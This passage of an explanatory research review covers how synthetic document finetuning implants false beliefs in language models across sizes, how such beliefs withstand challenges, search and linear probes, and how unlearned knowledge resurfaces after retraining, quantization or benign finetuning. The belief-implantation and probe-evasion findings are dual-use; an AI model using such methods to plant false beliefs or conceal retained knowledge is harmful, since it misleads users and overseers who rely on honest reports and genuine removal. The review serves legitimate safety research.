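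The variety of the documents made a large difference. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked the model about the fact directly, but much worse on the indirect tasks. Testing only with direct questions would have missed this difference.

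### Challenges and longer reasoning

Prompting did much worse than document training when the researchers challenged the model. In one test, a system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted Llama then correctly said that Kansas voters had rejected the abortion amendment, but the document-trained Llama still reported that it had passed by 52% to 48%. Document-trained beliefs also mostly survived a four-turn debate with Claude 4 Sonnet and a request to find errors in a text that stated the false fact.

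Egregiously false facts were again the exception. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the model assigned to the false answer before training explained nearly 60% of the variance in most measures of success.

Egregious facts also needed more data. Implanting plausible ones usually took 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and repeating a small set worked well. For an egregious claim about a programming convention, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones lowered the belief rate from 80% to 50%, with the same amount of training.

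Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and tested whether longer reasoning would weaken its belief in them. None of the four methods they used to lengthen the reasoning did so consistently, and the model changed its position while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. This is better evidence about reasoning models than earlier editing studies, which used short chains of facts. But the longest reasoning traces were only about 1,200 tokens, because the model repeated itself beyond that. Slocum and colleagues also point out that current training may not teach models to question what they firmly believe, and that later training might.

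Search results did more to weaken belief in the implanted fact, which fell substantially when a simulated web search returned the true account. But a search result with the false account changed the original model's answers to a similar degree, so the drop doesn't show that the belief was shallow. Even so, an edit to a frontier system with a real search tool could fail as soon as the system looks up the fact.

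### Reading the model's hidden states

A model could also give the false answer while still representing it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. They trained the first probes on layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, using 200 examples, to separate true from false statements about ordinary subjects. After either document training or prompting, these probes usually classified the implanted fact as true and the original fact as false. Since prompted beliefs often collapsed when challenged, passing this test is weak evidence of a deep change.

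In the second, stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out, treating a high error rate as a sign of genuine belief. The probes correctly classified most of the implanted false facts as false, but they misclassified all the events after the end of the training data and three of the five before it.

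A probe may detect a false fact even when the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement sounded.

The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter model to save compute, noting that belief stays constant or grows with model size. But their comparison across sizes measured the models' answers, not their hidden states, so a larger model's hidden states might still separate implanted facts from real ones more clearly.

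### From 1 billion parameters to GPT-4.1

Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On open questions, the belief rate was near its maximum in small models and stayed roughly flat as size increased. It rose with size on two harder tests. In one, the model chose between a true and a false answer, and in the other, it compared full descriptions of the true and false versions of the world. The researchers suggest that larger models generalize better from a small amount of fine-tuning data.

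The settings may have favoured Llama 3 70B, one of the larger models, because Slocum and colleagues developed the procedure on it. It had the highest belief rates, while Gemma and Qwen 3 without reasoning sometimes scored about 20% lower on the harder tests. But this tuning cannot easily explain the flat or rising trends in the other families, so the evidence that the method works in models of up to about 70 billion parameters is fairly good.

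Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4.1 models on synthetic conversations because OpenAI did not offer training on plain documents. This format had also worked on Llama. The implanted beliefs were strongest in GPT-4.1 itself, the largest model of the series. These results are the most direct evidence from a proprietary model, but OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, and GPT-4.1 is now well behind the frontier.

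The method has since produced more mixed results on mixture-of-experts models. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) of Apollo Research worked mainly with GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B. They used LoRA as usual, with no special treatment of the router. The models could recall the implanted facts when asked directly, but often did not act on them in other tasks.

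To make the models use the facts, Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag, left out the web pages in some experiments, and wrote documents closer to the tasks they planned to test. The first two changes removed protections that had kept the facts out of unrelated answers. They think it plausible that the failure to generalize is mainly a problem of smaller models, but they did not test this.

Training also damaged some models. GPT-OSS-120B ended 2% to 10% of its responses with random text, while Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, almost never did. So one of the largest open models can be trained this way with almost none of this damage, but Højmark and Scheurer don't give a belief rate for Kimi K2.5. Some of their trained models also scored lower on tests of instruction following and general knowledge.

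The damage may come from adding the documents after chat training. In a comment on the post, another researcher described adding them to Nemotron 3 120B before its chat training. That model reportedly acted on the implanted facts and was as capable as a version trained without the documents.

Work on newer proprietary models has had a somewhat different goal. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* trained Gemini 3 Flash on synthetic documents, followed by chat training, to shape its character rather than its factual beliefs. The paper attributes the traits' robustness in unfamiliar situations to the chat training, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of documents alone.

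### One model for any fact in the prompt

The standard procedure needs a new fine-tuning run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to believe whatever fact appears in a special tag in its prompt. They trained their main model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about 1,025 facts, each document preceded by its fact in the tag, and then tested it on new facts. For comparison, they trained 25 models in the standard way, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

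An answer counted as belief only if it was consistent with the fact and never cited the prompt as the source, even in the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the original Qwen met this standard 9% of the time, rising to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. On questions about consequences and on rough estimates, the single model came close to the 25 standard ones, except for events after its training data ended. It did worse than they did on practical tasks because it often mentioned the prompt.

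The beliefs were less stable when a user objected. In each conversation, the user said twice that reliable sources contradicted the model. The original Qwen, given the false fact in its prompt, maintained it through both objections in 0.6% of conversations. The prompt-conditioned model did so in 47%, and in 55% after reinforcement learning that rewarded it for using the fact without citing the prompt. On the 25 facts in the main comparison, the standard models maintained the false fact more often than the prompt-conditioned model did before or after reinforcement learning.

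The hidden states gave a different impression. Sutradhar and Roger translated them into words and counted how many of the ten most likely words related to falsity, such as "wrong" or "mistaken". Just after a false fact in the prompt, the count averaged 0.53 in the original model and 0.01 in the prompt-conditioned one. But a similar count, taken while the prompt-conditioned model answered, did not predict which facts would survive the objections (a correlation of 0.03), so the absence of such words is poor evidence of a firm belief.

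Standard training made the models worse at recognizing made-up entities, though their scores on three general benchmarks did not change measurably. The original Qwen gave an average probability of 0.8% that invented entities, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. After standard training on a single false fact, the average was 34%, compared with 12% for the prompt-conditioned model.

Sutradhar and Roger got less convincing results from the one larger model they tested, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it followed the fact in the tag about 90% of the time, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It mostly seems to have learned to follow the tag. Qwen3.6 is also a newer generation than Qwen3, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, which they leave to future work.

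### Separating size from method

There are good reasons to expect document training to transfer to larger models better than editing a chosen layer does. It doesn't require finding the right layer, which was the least transferable part of the earlier editing methods. Training can also change weights throughout the model, so it may affect several of the backup routes to a fact that Hochman and colleagues described. If larger models also learn more from the same text, the method should become more effective as models get larger.

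The comparison with AlphaEdit doesn't prove this explanation. Slocum and colleagues tested AlphaEdit only on a 70-billion-parameter model, so its failure may have nothing to do with size. They found that long phrases gave AlphaEdit noisy keys, while short ones left out the context that connected the separate claims. They also chose the layer to edit by causal tracing, which had been a poor guide in earlier studies. Giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each claim did not consistently help.

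Some of their other results suggest that the content of the training data matters more than the size of the weight change. LoRA adapters of rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit, implanted strong beliefs after ten passes through the documents. A low-rank change can therefore encode a belief that generalizes. But this doesn't show whether the change could be confined to a single layer, because LoRA adapters usually modify many layers.

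The method could also work less well on larger models. They contain more knowledge, so a claim that is merely unusual relative to what an 8-billion-parameter model has learned may be egregious relative to what a frontier system has learned, and plausibility was one of the best predictors of success. A more capable model might also identify the documents as fabricated. When Slocum and colleagues tested this by adding a warning to every document that its contents were false, only belief in the egregious facts fell. Training Llama on a description of the method beforehand made no difference.

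Training the model on conversations that told it to pretend the claim was true did not make it believe the claim. The model may have learned to play a role without changing what it would say as itself. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* found a related effect after training on documents that said Qwen3 believed a certain false claim. The model acted as if it believed the claim when its system prompt called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. If stronger models more readily treat false documents as part of a role, implanting beliefs through synthetic documents could become less reliable with scale.

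A clearer test would train several sizes of one model family on either varied documents or short statements, updating either all layers or a single matrix, in all four combinations. Yang and colleagues have already trained a single matrix in a 72-billion-parameter model, so the large runs are feasible. If training one matrix on varied documents worked as well as training all layers at every size, the data would explain the advantage. If it fell behind only in the larger models, which weights are trained would matter more as models grow. The models would have to assign similar probabilities to the facts before training, or differences in those starting probabilities could look like effects of size.

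## Unlearning facts after training: size sweeps that disagree

Unlike synthetic document training, unlearning doesn't train a model toward a new belief, so the result depends heavily on how researchers define the loss, when they stop training and how they test for remaining knowledge. In one size sweep, larger models kept more of the facts they seemed to have lost, but in another, the amount kept was about the same at every size.

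### Four ways to make an answer less likely

Both sweeps used methods that minimise a forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to the answer to be forgotten, p₀ the probability that the model gave it before unlearning, and n the number of tokens in the answer. Four common forget losses are:

- gradient ascent: log p
- negative preference optimization (NPO): (2/β) log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)
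- SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO: (2/β) log(1 + p^(β/n))
- refusal training: −log P("I don't know")

The constant β controls how soon the second and third losses level off. SimNPO also has an optional constant, left out here, which Krishnan and colleagues set to zero.

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point because its loss is log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the answer being unlearned. Halving p always lowers this loss by 0.69, whether p falls from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.0008 to 0.0004. Training therefore keeps changing the weights at full strength long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and those weights also hold everything else the model knows.

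NPO's training signal weakens as the probability of the unwanted answer, p, falls below its value in the original model, p₀. With β = 1, the first halving of p lowers the loss by 0.58, but once p is a thousandth of p₀, another halving lowers it by only 0.001. Because NPO measures progress against the original model, the strength of the signal for each answer also depends on the answer's length and how probable it was at the start. SimNPO drops this comparison and uses the average probability per token instead.

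Refusal training instead teaches the model a replacement answer. Its loss has no term for the old answer, which becomes less likely only because the new one becomes more likely.

The retain loss is usually either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on that set. Krishnan and colleagues also trained their models to keep predicting the text of the questions, including those whose answers the models were meant to forget. This made unlearning more stable, especially in the larger models.

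### When to stop

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) show that doubling the learning rate can turn gradient ascent from ineffective to destructive. They tried to remove 1,750 little-known facts from an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model still scored 0.94 out of 1 for recall of those facts and 0.99 for the facts it was meant to keep. At 0.00002, the scores were 0.02 and 0.04. Across experiments, one pass over the data was usually too little and three or more ruined the model, so they settled on two.

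Researchers often deal with this by saving the model at several points and choosing the best one afterwards. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, built the stopping point into the method, which they call MASC. For each token of a forgotten answer, MASC compares the original token with the model's strongest alternatives:

share = P(original token) / (P(original token) + P(strongest alternatives))

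MASC pushes a token down only while its share is above or just below a threshold. It stops when fewer than about half the tokens in a small sample of forgotten answers have shares above that threshold. The TOFU tests used ten alternatives and a threshold of 0.7.

Meeting the threshold limits how often the model can reproduce an answer word for word. If 11 of an answer's 20 tokens have shares of at most 0.7, the probability of the whole answer is at most 0.7¹¹, or about 2%. This limit does not cover rewordings. On Llama-2-7B, MASC took 88 seconds, and the other methods took 305 to 983.

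### Biographies in small GPT-2 models

Krishnan and colleagues wanted to know whether removing the answer to a question also removes the underlying fact. They trained their four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about only half of those people. By the end of training, the models scored about 80% on questions about the other half, which they could answer only by drawing on the biographies.

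The researchers then had the model unlearn the answers to one type of question at a time, such as where a person had worked, without using the biographies. Afterwards they tested each fact by asking the question and by giving the model a biography that stopped just before the fact.

With gradient ascent, the gap between the two scores widened as the models grew. The larger models stopped answering the questions but completed more of the biographies correctly. SimNPO gave a similar result. With refusal training, biography scores never fell below 98%, probably because the models had only memorized "I don't know" as a reply to questions. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that complete erasure becomes harder as models grow.

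The unlearning settings also changed with size, which weakens that conclusion. The 20-million and 50-million-parameter models used a learning rate of 0.0002 and a retain weight of 20, while the 124-million and 210-million-parameter models used 0.00008 and 25. The lower learning rate and higher retain weight could by themselves leave more of the biographies intact. Comparing only models with the same settings avoids this problem but covers a much narrower range of sizes.

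### Invented authors in Qwen2.5

Di Gennaro and colleagues ran their sweep on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on all of TOFU's invented authors, then used either MASC or SimNPO to remove a tenth of them. They measured how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduced, both for the original questions and for paraphrased ones, and fitted each set of scores with a power law:

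score = C × (number of parameters)^exponent

Before unlearning, the exponent was 0.269 for the original questions and 0.111 for the paraphrased ones. With these exponents, the 14-fold increase in size from the smallest model to the largest doubles the first score and raises the second by about a third. Larger models had memorized the exact questions and answers especially well, and at 7 billion parameters the score was already close to its maximum.

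After unlearning, the trend had nearly vanished.

| Score after unlearning | Exponent, SimNPO | Exponent, MASC |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | −0.004 | 0.018 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.019 | −0.041 |
| Model utility | 0.149 | 0.157 |

The two forget scores rose and fell without a clear direction, so their fits are poor and the exponents don't reflect a clear trend. Utility rose steadily, by about half from the smallest model to the largest. Di Gennaro and colleagues conclude that size mainly improves what a model keeps, and that how much of the forgotten material remains depends little on size.

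That second conclusion may partly reflect a floor in the measurement. After unlearning, the fitted score on the original questions was about 0.4 at every size. In the same paper, a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned without the forgotten authors also scored 0.4 on questions about them, probably because many TOFU answers repeat words from the question. Because a model never trained on the authors scores about as high as the unlearned ones, this score can't show whether some unlearned models retain more than others.

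The models also started from different scores, which further complicates the comparison. Before any training on TOFU, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 0.20 on the original questions and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.43. The largest model therefore ended slightly below its starting score, while the smallest ended at about twice its own. The larger model may have forgotten more completely, or the small model may have learned the style of TOFU's answers during fine-tuning and kept it.

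A model can also score low and still retain the knowledge. In another of the paper's tests, SimNPO reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's word-for-word recall of Harry Potter passages from 99.7% to zero. When Di Gennaro and colleagues reduced the precision of the unlearned model's weights to four bits each, recall rose back to 71%.

### How both results can be true

A simple example produces both patterns. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of up to three parts. Part a helps with every prompt about the fact, part q helps only with questions, and part b helps only with completing a biography. A small model has room only for part a, which equals 2. A large model has all three parts, each equal to 2.

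Before unlearning, the small model's log-odds are 2 for both kinds of prompt, which is a probability of 88%. The large model's log-odds are 2 + 2 = 4, which is a probability of 98%.

Suppose we now train both models on the question until its log-odds reach −2, a probability of 12%. In the small model, a has to fall from 2 to −2, and the biography's log-odds fall with it. In the large model, the total has to fall by 6. Gradient descent divides the change equally between a and q, so both end at −1. The biography's log-odds are then −1 + 2 = 1, a probability of 73%.

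| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Question, before | 88% | 98% |
| Biography, before | 88% | 98% |
| Question, after | 12% | 12% |
| Biography, after | 12% | 73% |

A researcher who tested the models only with questions would find that the large model had memorized more at first but that both ended up at the same level, as in the Qwen2.5 sweep. Testing with the biographies too would show that much more was left in the large model, as in the GPT-2 sweep.

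The two studies differ in this way. Krishnan and colleagues' models learned each fact from running text, over 100 passes, and the researchers later went back to that text. The Qwen2.5 models learned about the invented authors only from questions and answers, during a short fine-tuning, so they had no separate biography to complete. Answering a paraphrased question probably uses much the same parts of the model as answering the original.

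The example assumes that larger models develop more separate routes to a fact, which neither study tested. It also doesn't explain why utility rose with size. The largest GPT-2 model has less than half as many parameters as the smallest Qwen2.5 model, so the trend could also change between those sizes.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Researchers could fine-tune the Qwen2.5 models on both biographies and questions, unlearn only the questions, and then prompt them to complete the biographies. If larger models completed more of the biographies, the choice of probe would explain most of the disagreement.

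### Facts that appear often

The frequency effect that Krishnan and colleagues found was more consistent across sizes. All four GPT-2 models kept more of the frequent biographies than of the rare ones with both gradient ascent and SimNPO. Refusal training didn't show the effect because it removed almost nothing from either group.

In these models, frequency was the only planned difference between the two groups. For the real facts in OLMo-7B, the researchers counted how often each subject appears within 200 tokens of the answer in the training data.

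| Type of fact | Median count, rare group | Median count, frequent group |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 |
| Mixed questions from zsRE | 226 | 185,913 |

Researchers unlearned 100 facts from OLMo-7B at a time, all from one frequency group, and used facts of medium frequency as the retain set. For the same loss of utility, scores on paraphrased questions fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Even where those scores fell, the model could still judge the frequent facts true or false, and its score on that task stayed at 99% or higher. So OLMo-7B, which is more than 30 times the size of the largest GPT-2 model, also kept facts that it no longer gave when asked directly.

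The capital of China appears more often than the capital of Aruba, but a model also knows many more related facts about China, which limits the comparison. Good settings were also hard to find, and Krishnan and colleagues saw OLMo collapse more often than forget properly. Scores on two multiple-choice tests of general ability held steady even when the model got much worse at answering ordinary questions.

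Frequency is only one source of difficulty. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026), for instance, links difficulty to how deep in the network the model processes an item.

### Popular entities in LLaMA-3 and Gemma

Because the training data for most models is not public, Borisiuk and colleagues used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency in that data. Their benchmark, UNLamb, contains roughly 11,600 questions about real entities, and each forget set contains either the least viewed or the most viewed ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on all the questions, then unlearned a tenth of them. They conclude that popular facts are harder to remove and that the problem grows with model size.

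The smaller models provide little support for the second claim. After fine-tuning, the 1- and 3-billion-parameter models scored only 0.16 and 0.21 on the rare facts, so there was little knowledge for unlearning to remove. Borisiuk and colleagues acknowledge that only the 8-billion-parameter model allows a clear comparison between rare and popular facts.

For popular facts alone, the damage does not rise steadily with size either, but peaks at 3 billion parameters. Gradient ascent removed 40% of the recall that models should have kept at 1 billion parameters, 74% at 3 billion and 59% at 8 billion. With NPO the losses were 30%, 63% and 16%, so the largest model lost the least.

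The next table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. In each cell, the first number is recall of the facts to be forgotten and the second is recall of the facts to be kept. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with a retain loss. RMU pushes the model's hidden states for the forget set towards a random direction.

| Method | Removing rare facts | Removing popular facts |
|---|---|---|
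| Before unlearning | 0.97 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.19 / 0.41 |
| Gradient difference | 0.85 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| NPO | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.83 |
| RMU | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.88 / 0.60 |

Popular facts were harder to remove than rare facts with gradient difference and RMU. Gradient ascent and NPO removed popular facts faster than rare ones, but also erased more retained knowledge in the process. With gradient ascent, each point of recall removed from the forget set lowered retained recall by 0.36 points for rare facts and 0.72 for popular ones. With NPO, the reductions were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.27 points. Gradient ascent had also progressed further in unlearning the popular facts, which may contribute to the difference, since damage can speed up as unlearning continues.

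Borisiuk and colleagues also say that popular facts need more aggressive settings. The LLaMA results for gradient ascent contradict this. With the larger forget set of 1,750 facts and the lowest learning rate, gradient ascent halved recall of popular facts and barely affected recall of rare ones. The Gemma 7B results fit the claim much better, since gradient ascent lowered recall from 0.46 to 0.25 for rare facts but only from 0.91 to 0.85 for popular ones. Borisiuk and colleagues treat the two models as showing the same barrier, even though gradient ascent mainly affected popular facts in LLaMA and rare facts in Gemma.

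The model also learned many of the rare and popular facts at different times. Before fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 0.05 on the rarest 15% of facts and 0.54 on the most popular 15%. It knew many of the popular facts from pretraining but learned most of the rare ones during fine-tuning, immediately before it had to forget them. Any difference between the groups could therefore come from when the model learned the facts as well as from how often it saw them.

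As with OLMo, most of the damage did not show up on a general test. Gradient ascent on popular facts cut the 8-billion-parameter model's recall of facts it was meant to keep from 0.99 to 0.41, but its MMLU score fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%.

### From 1 billion to 123 billion parameters

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of sizes, with 13 models from six families, the largest a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters. The study changed one fact in each of four subjects, such as the year in which scientists discovered the DNA double helix, using between 1 and 10,000 training examples. It used AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning.

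Luo and colleagues report that small models change after few examples but lose unrelated knowledge, while larger models need more examples and keep more of that knowledge. They also find that unlearning rarely removes the targeted fact completely.

The LLaMA editing results give good support to the claim about preservation. Each model had 12 runs, covering facts in four subjects at three levels of detail. After 1,000 examples, accuracy on unrelated MMLU questions had fallen to about chance in 7 of the 12 runs at 1 billion parameters, all 12 at 3 billion, 2 at 8 billion and none at 70 billion. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because accuracy did not fall that far in any run of Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smallest models.

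The evidence on how quickly models of different sizes unlearn is much weaker. All questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. The LLaMA models' average accuracy after unlearning stayed below 25% at every model size and amount of data. Scores for a single subject and level move in steps of about 4 points, which suggests each comes from only 24 questions. Differences of a few points between curves below chance don't show which model learned or forgot faster.

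As Luo and colleagues used it, ReLearn is also closer to editing than to the other unlearning methods, because it trains the model on a new version of the fact. A model can fail this test by keeping the old fact or by failing to learn the new one, and accuracy alone does not distinguish these two failures.

### What held at every size

Studies of models that take images as well as text disagree about the effect of size, even when they use the same pair of models. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5 at 7 and 13 billion parameters and found that the larger model retained more of the knowledge it was meant to keep but was harder to make forget. With gradient difference, the larger model scored 78% on retained knowledge and the smaller one scored 75%.

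*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) tested the same two sizes on forgetting people. One method had almost no effect on the smaller model, which still scored 98% on the people it should have forgotten. The same method reduced the larger model's score to 55% but heavily damaged what that model should have kept. Another method left both sizes at 42%. In the Qwen3-VL family, the 8-billion-parameter model forgot more than the 4-billion one but also kept less, scoring 64% on retained people compared with the smaller model's 94%. Larger models therefore do not always forget less or keep more.

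More consistently, methods that removed much of the forget set from language models also damaged some of what they were meant to preserve, at both small and large sizes. The Qwen2.5 sweep and the NPO results on LLaMA suggest that this damage was sometimes smaller in larger models, but none of these experiments found a size at which substantial forgetting caused no damage.

Researchers also usually found more remaining knowledge when they changed the kind of prompt than when they only reworded the question. With other kinds of prompts, GPT-2 models completed biographies and OLMo-7B recognized true statements. In the second LLaVA study, a method that had reduced the main score to 42% at both sizes left the score on another test of remaining knowledge at 100%. These results are the best reason to doubt that remaining knowledge is independent of model size, because the sweep that supports that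 claim asked only questions, on a test where a model that had never seen the material scored about as well.

The frequency effect held at every model size tested with controlled training data, but the largest of those models has 210 million parameters. The effect also appeared for real facts in OLMo-7B, which adds a single larger size. The LLaMA results show that popularity can make facts easier or harder to unlearn, depending on the method. Neither the GPT-2 sweep nor the Qwen2.5 sweep tested relearning, so they can't show whether forgotten answers would return faster in a larger model.

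## Whether unlearned knowledge comes back

When researchers have further trained unlearned models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, much of the forgotten knowledge has usually returned. Distilling the unlearned model into a new one prevents this much better, but the evidence comes from models of at most 2 billion parameters.

### A test for removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year had been 1949, and the model had learned that instead. If unlearning removes the fact, the weights afterwards should not reveal which of the two years the model once knew:

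I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights after. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Nobody can compute how much unlearned knowledge remains in a real language model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining. They choose facts where knowing one doesn't help anyone guess another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn them all. They then retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. The retraining data contains nothing about the facts being tested, so if the model can answer questions about them again, the knowledge was still in its weights.

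recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

One study tested three unlearning methods, including RMU, on Llama 3 8B and kept the loss of other knowledge to 5% or less. For facts learned in pretraining, retraining had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Retraining still brought back much of the forgotten material after stronger unlearning with RMU had reduced accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

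The ratio slightly overstates recovery because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores gives a recovery rate of 81%, which is still most of the knowledge.

Deeb and Roger checked the test with invented people and random birth years. After retraining on four fifths of these people, a model that had never seen them reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, so retraining on some people taught it almost nothing about the others. To get a model that certainly still contained the knowledge after unlearning, they trained the birth years into the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by changing only the second half. Unlearning lowered accuracy from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

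A low recovery rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because retraining on some facts might not restore the others if the model suppressed each fact by a separate mechanism.

The birth years also gave the one case in which unlearning seemed to last. When Deeb and Roger added them by fine-tuning and then unlearned them in the usual way, RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. If the fine-tuned model had scored close to 100%, those lower rates would mean that the unlearned models did about as well as a model that had never seen the data. This result comes from a single dataset, but it agrees with Chew and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuned knowledge is easier to unlearn.

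### Recovery from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters

Facts learned in fine-tuning can come back too. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) unlearned TOFU's invented authors from two Llama models, then briefly trained the models on a mixture of forgotten and retained material. For comparison, they trained models that had never seen the forgotten authors in the same way. The scores below measure how much of the forgotten answers each model could reproduce, from 0 to 1.

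| Model | 1B, before | 1B, after | 3B, before | 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the authors | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| RMU | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.76 |

The comparison models hardly changed, so the extra training did not simply teach the answers again. RMU looked best at 3 billion parameters before this training and worst after it.

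Some of the rise after gradient ascent may be general repair. Gradient ascent had cut the smaller model's utility to 0.20, and training on retained data alone brought it back to 0.60. A repaired model will score higher on almost any test. This explanation does not fit RMU, because the smaller model's utility was 0.56 after RMU and rose only slightly.

The results show no consistent trend with model size. The 3-billion-parameter model ended higher than the smaller one with gradient ascent and gradient difference, lower with NPO, and about the same with RMU. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-14B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. RMU lowered its accuracy from 58.3% to 47.9%, and training on retained data alone raised it to 55.2%, recovering 70% of the loss. The same training changed the original model's accuracy by only 0.2 points.

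Training on text only loosely related to the forgotten material can also bring it back. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* on models from Phi-1.5 to Llama-3-8B. On WMDP questions, a grading model gave Zephyr-7B's written answers an average of 5.9 out of 10 before unlearning and between 1.0 and 1.7 afterward, depending on the method. Training on general background text raised the average to between 5.1 and 5.2. The researchers checked that the text did not contain the answers, but this is a weaker control than training a model that never had the knowledge on the same text, since background text could help any model work out part of an answer. After unlearning with RMU, the knowledge returned only on multiple-choice questions, and the researchers could not get the model to write out full answers.

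A smaller experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that unlearned text returns more easily if it appeared more often in training. They trained Llama-2-7B on lists of names in which one particular pair appeared a varying number of times, then made the model unlearn the lists. Next, they trained it further on text that stopped at the first name of the pair. The model again produced the second name in every trial if the pair had appeared seven times, in 23% of trials if it had appeared three times, and in none if it had appeared once.

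Measurements of model internals also give little reason to think that current methods remove knowledge selectively. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) applied 12 unlearning methods to models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used the average squared gradient to measure how sensitive a model's loss on a text is to each weight, and how much unlearning changes that sensitivity. In Llama-3.1-8B, three methods changed the sensitivities by less than 1% on every kind of text. RMU changed them by 7.1% on hazardous text and 6.0% on harmless text from the same fields, a difference smaller than the uncertainty. Ataee and Triantafillou note that even a large change would not prove removal. The same method could also leave a different pattern in a different model, so it is risky to assume that a method tested on a small model will work the same way in a large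 one.

### Shared sentence form

Training an unlearned model on other text can restore forgotten knowledge that the text doesn't contain. Results from an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested that shared topics were the reason, since text closer in subject to the forgotten material seemed to restore more of it. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identified two problems with that comparison. The sets of related text were larger, so models trained on them for longer, and recovery rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when researchers measured it. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of training steps and took the best score from each, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a Harry Potter test, meaningless filler text restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

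The next experiment separated the effect of topic from the effect of wording. Llama-2-7B first unlearned ten TOFU authors. The test was whether it could still give each author's full name from their birthplace and date of birth. One group of models then trained on other questions about the same authors, and another trained on questions with the same wording as the test but about different authors.

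To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence)

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for questions about different authors and 0.23 for questions about the forgotten authors. With all three unlearning methods, training on the more similarly worded questions restored more names. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, these questions restored names within a few updates, while questions about the forgotten authors restored none, even though they often included the names the model had to recall.

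The names came back because unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrases that introduce them. Answers in TOFU repeat phrases such as "The full name of the author is" before giving a name. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning raised the model's loss much more on these phrases than on the names. Training on other authors restored the phrases, and the model then completed them with the names.

If so, varying the wording of the forget set should help. When the researchers paraphrased the questions before unlearning, no names returned after 50 unlearning steps. The average score on retained authors also improved, from 0.16 to 0.31, but 0.31 still means heavy damage.

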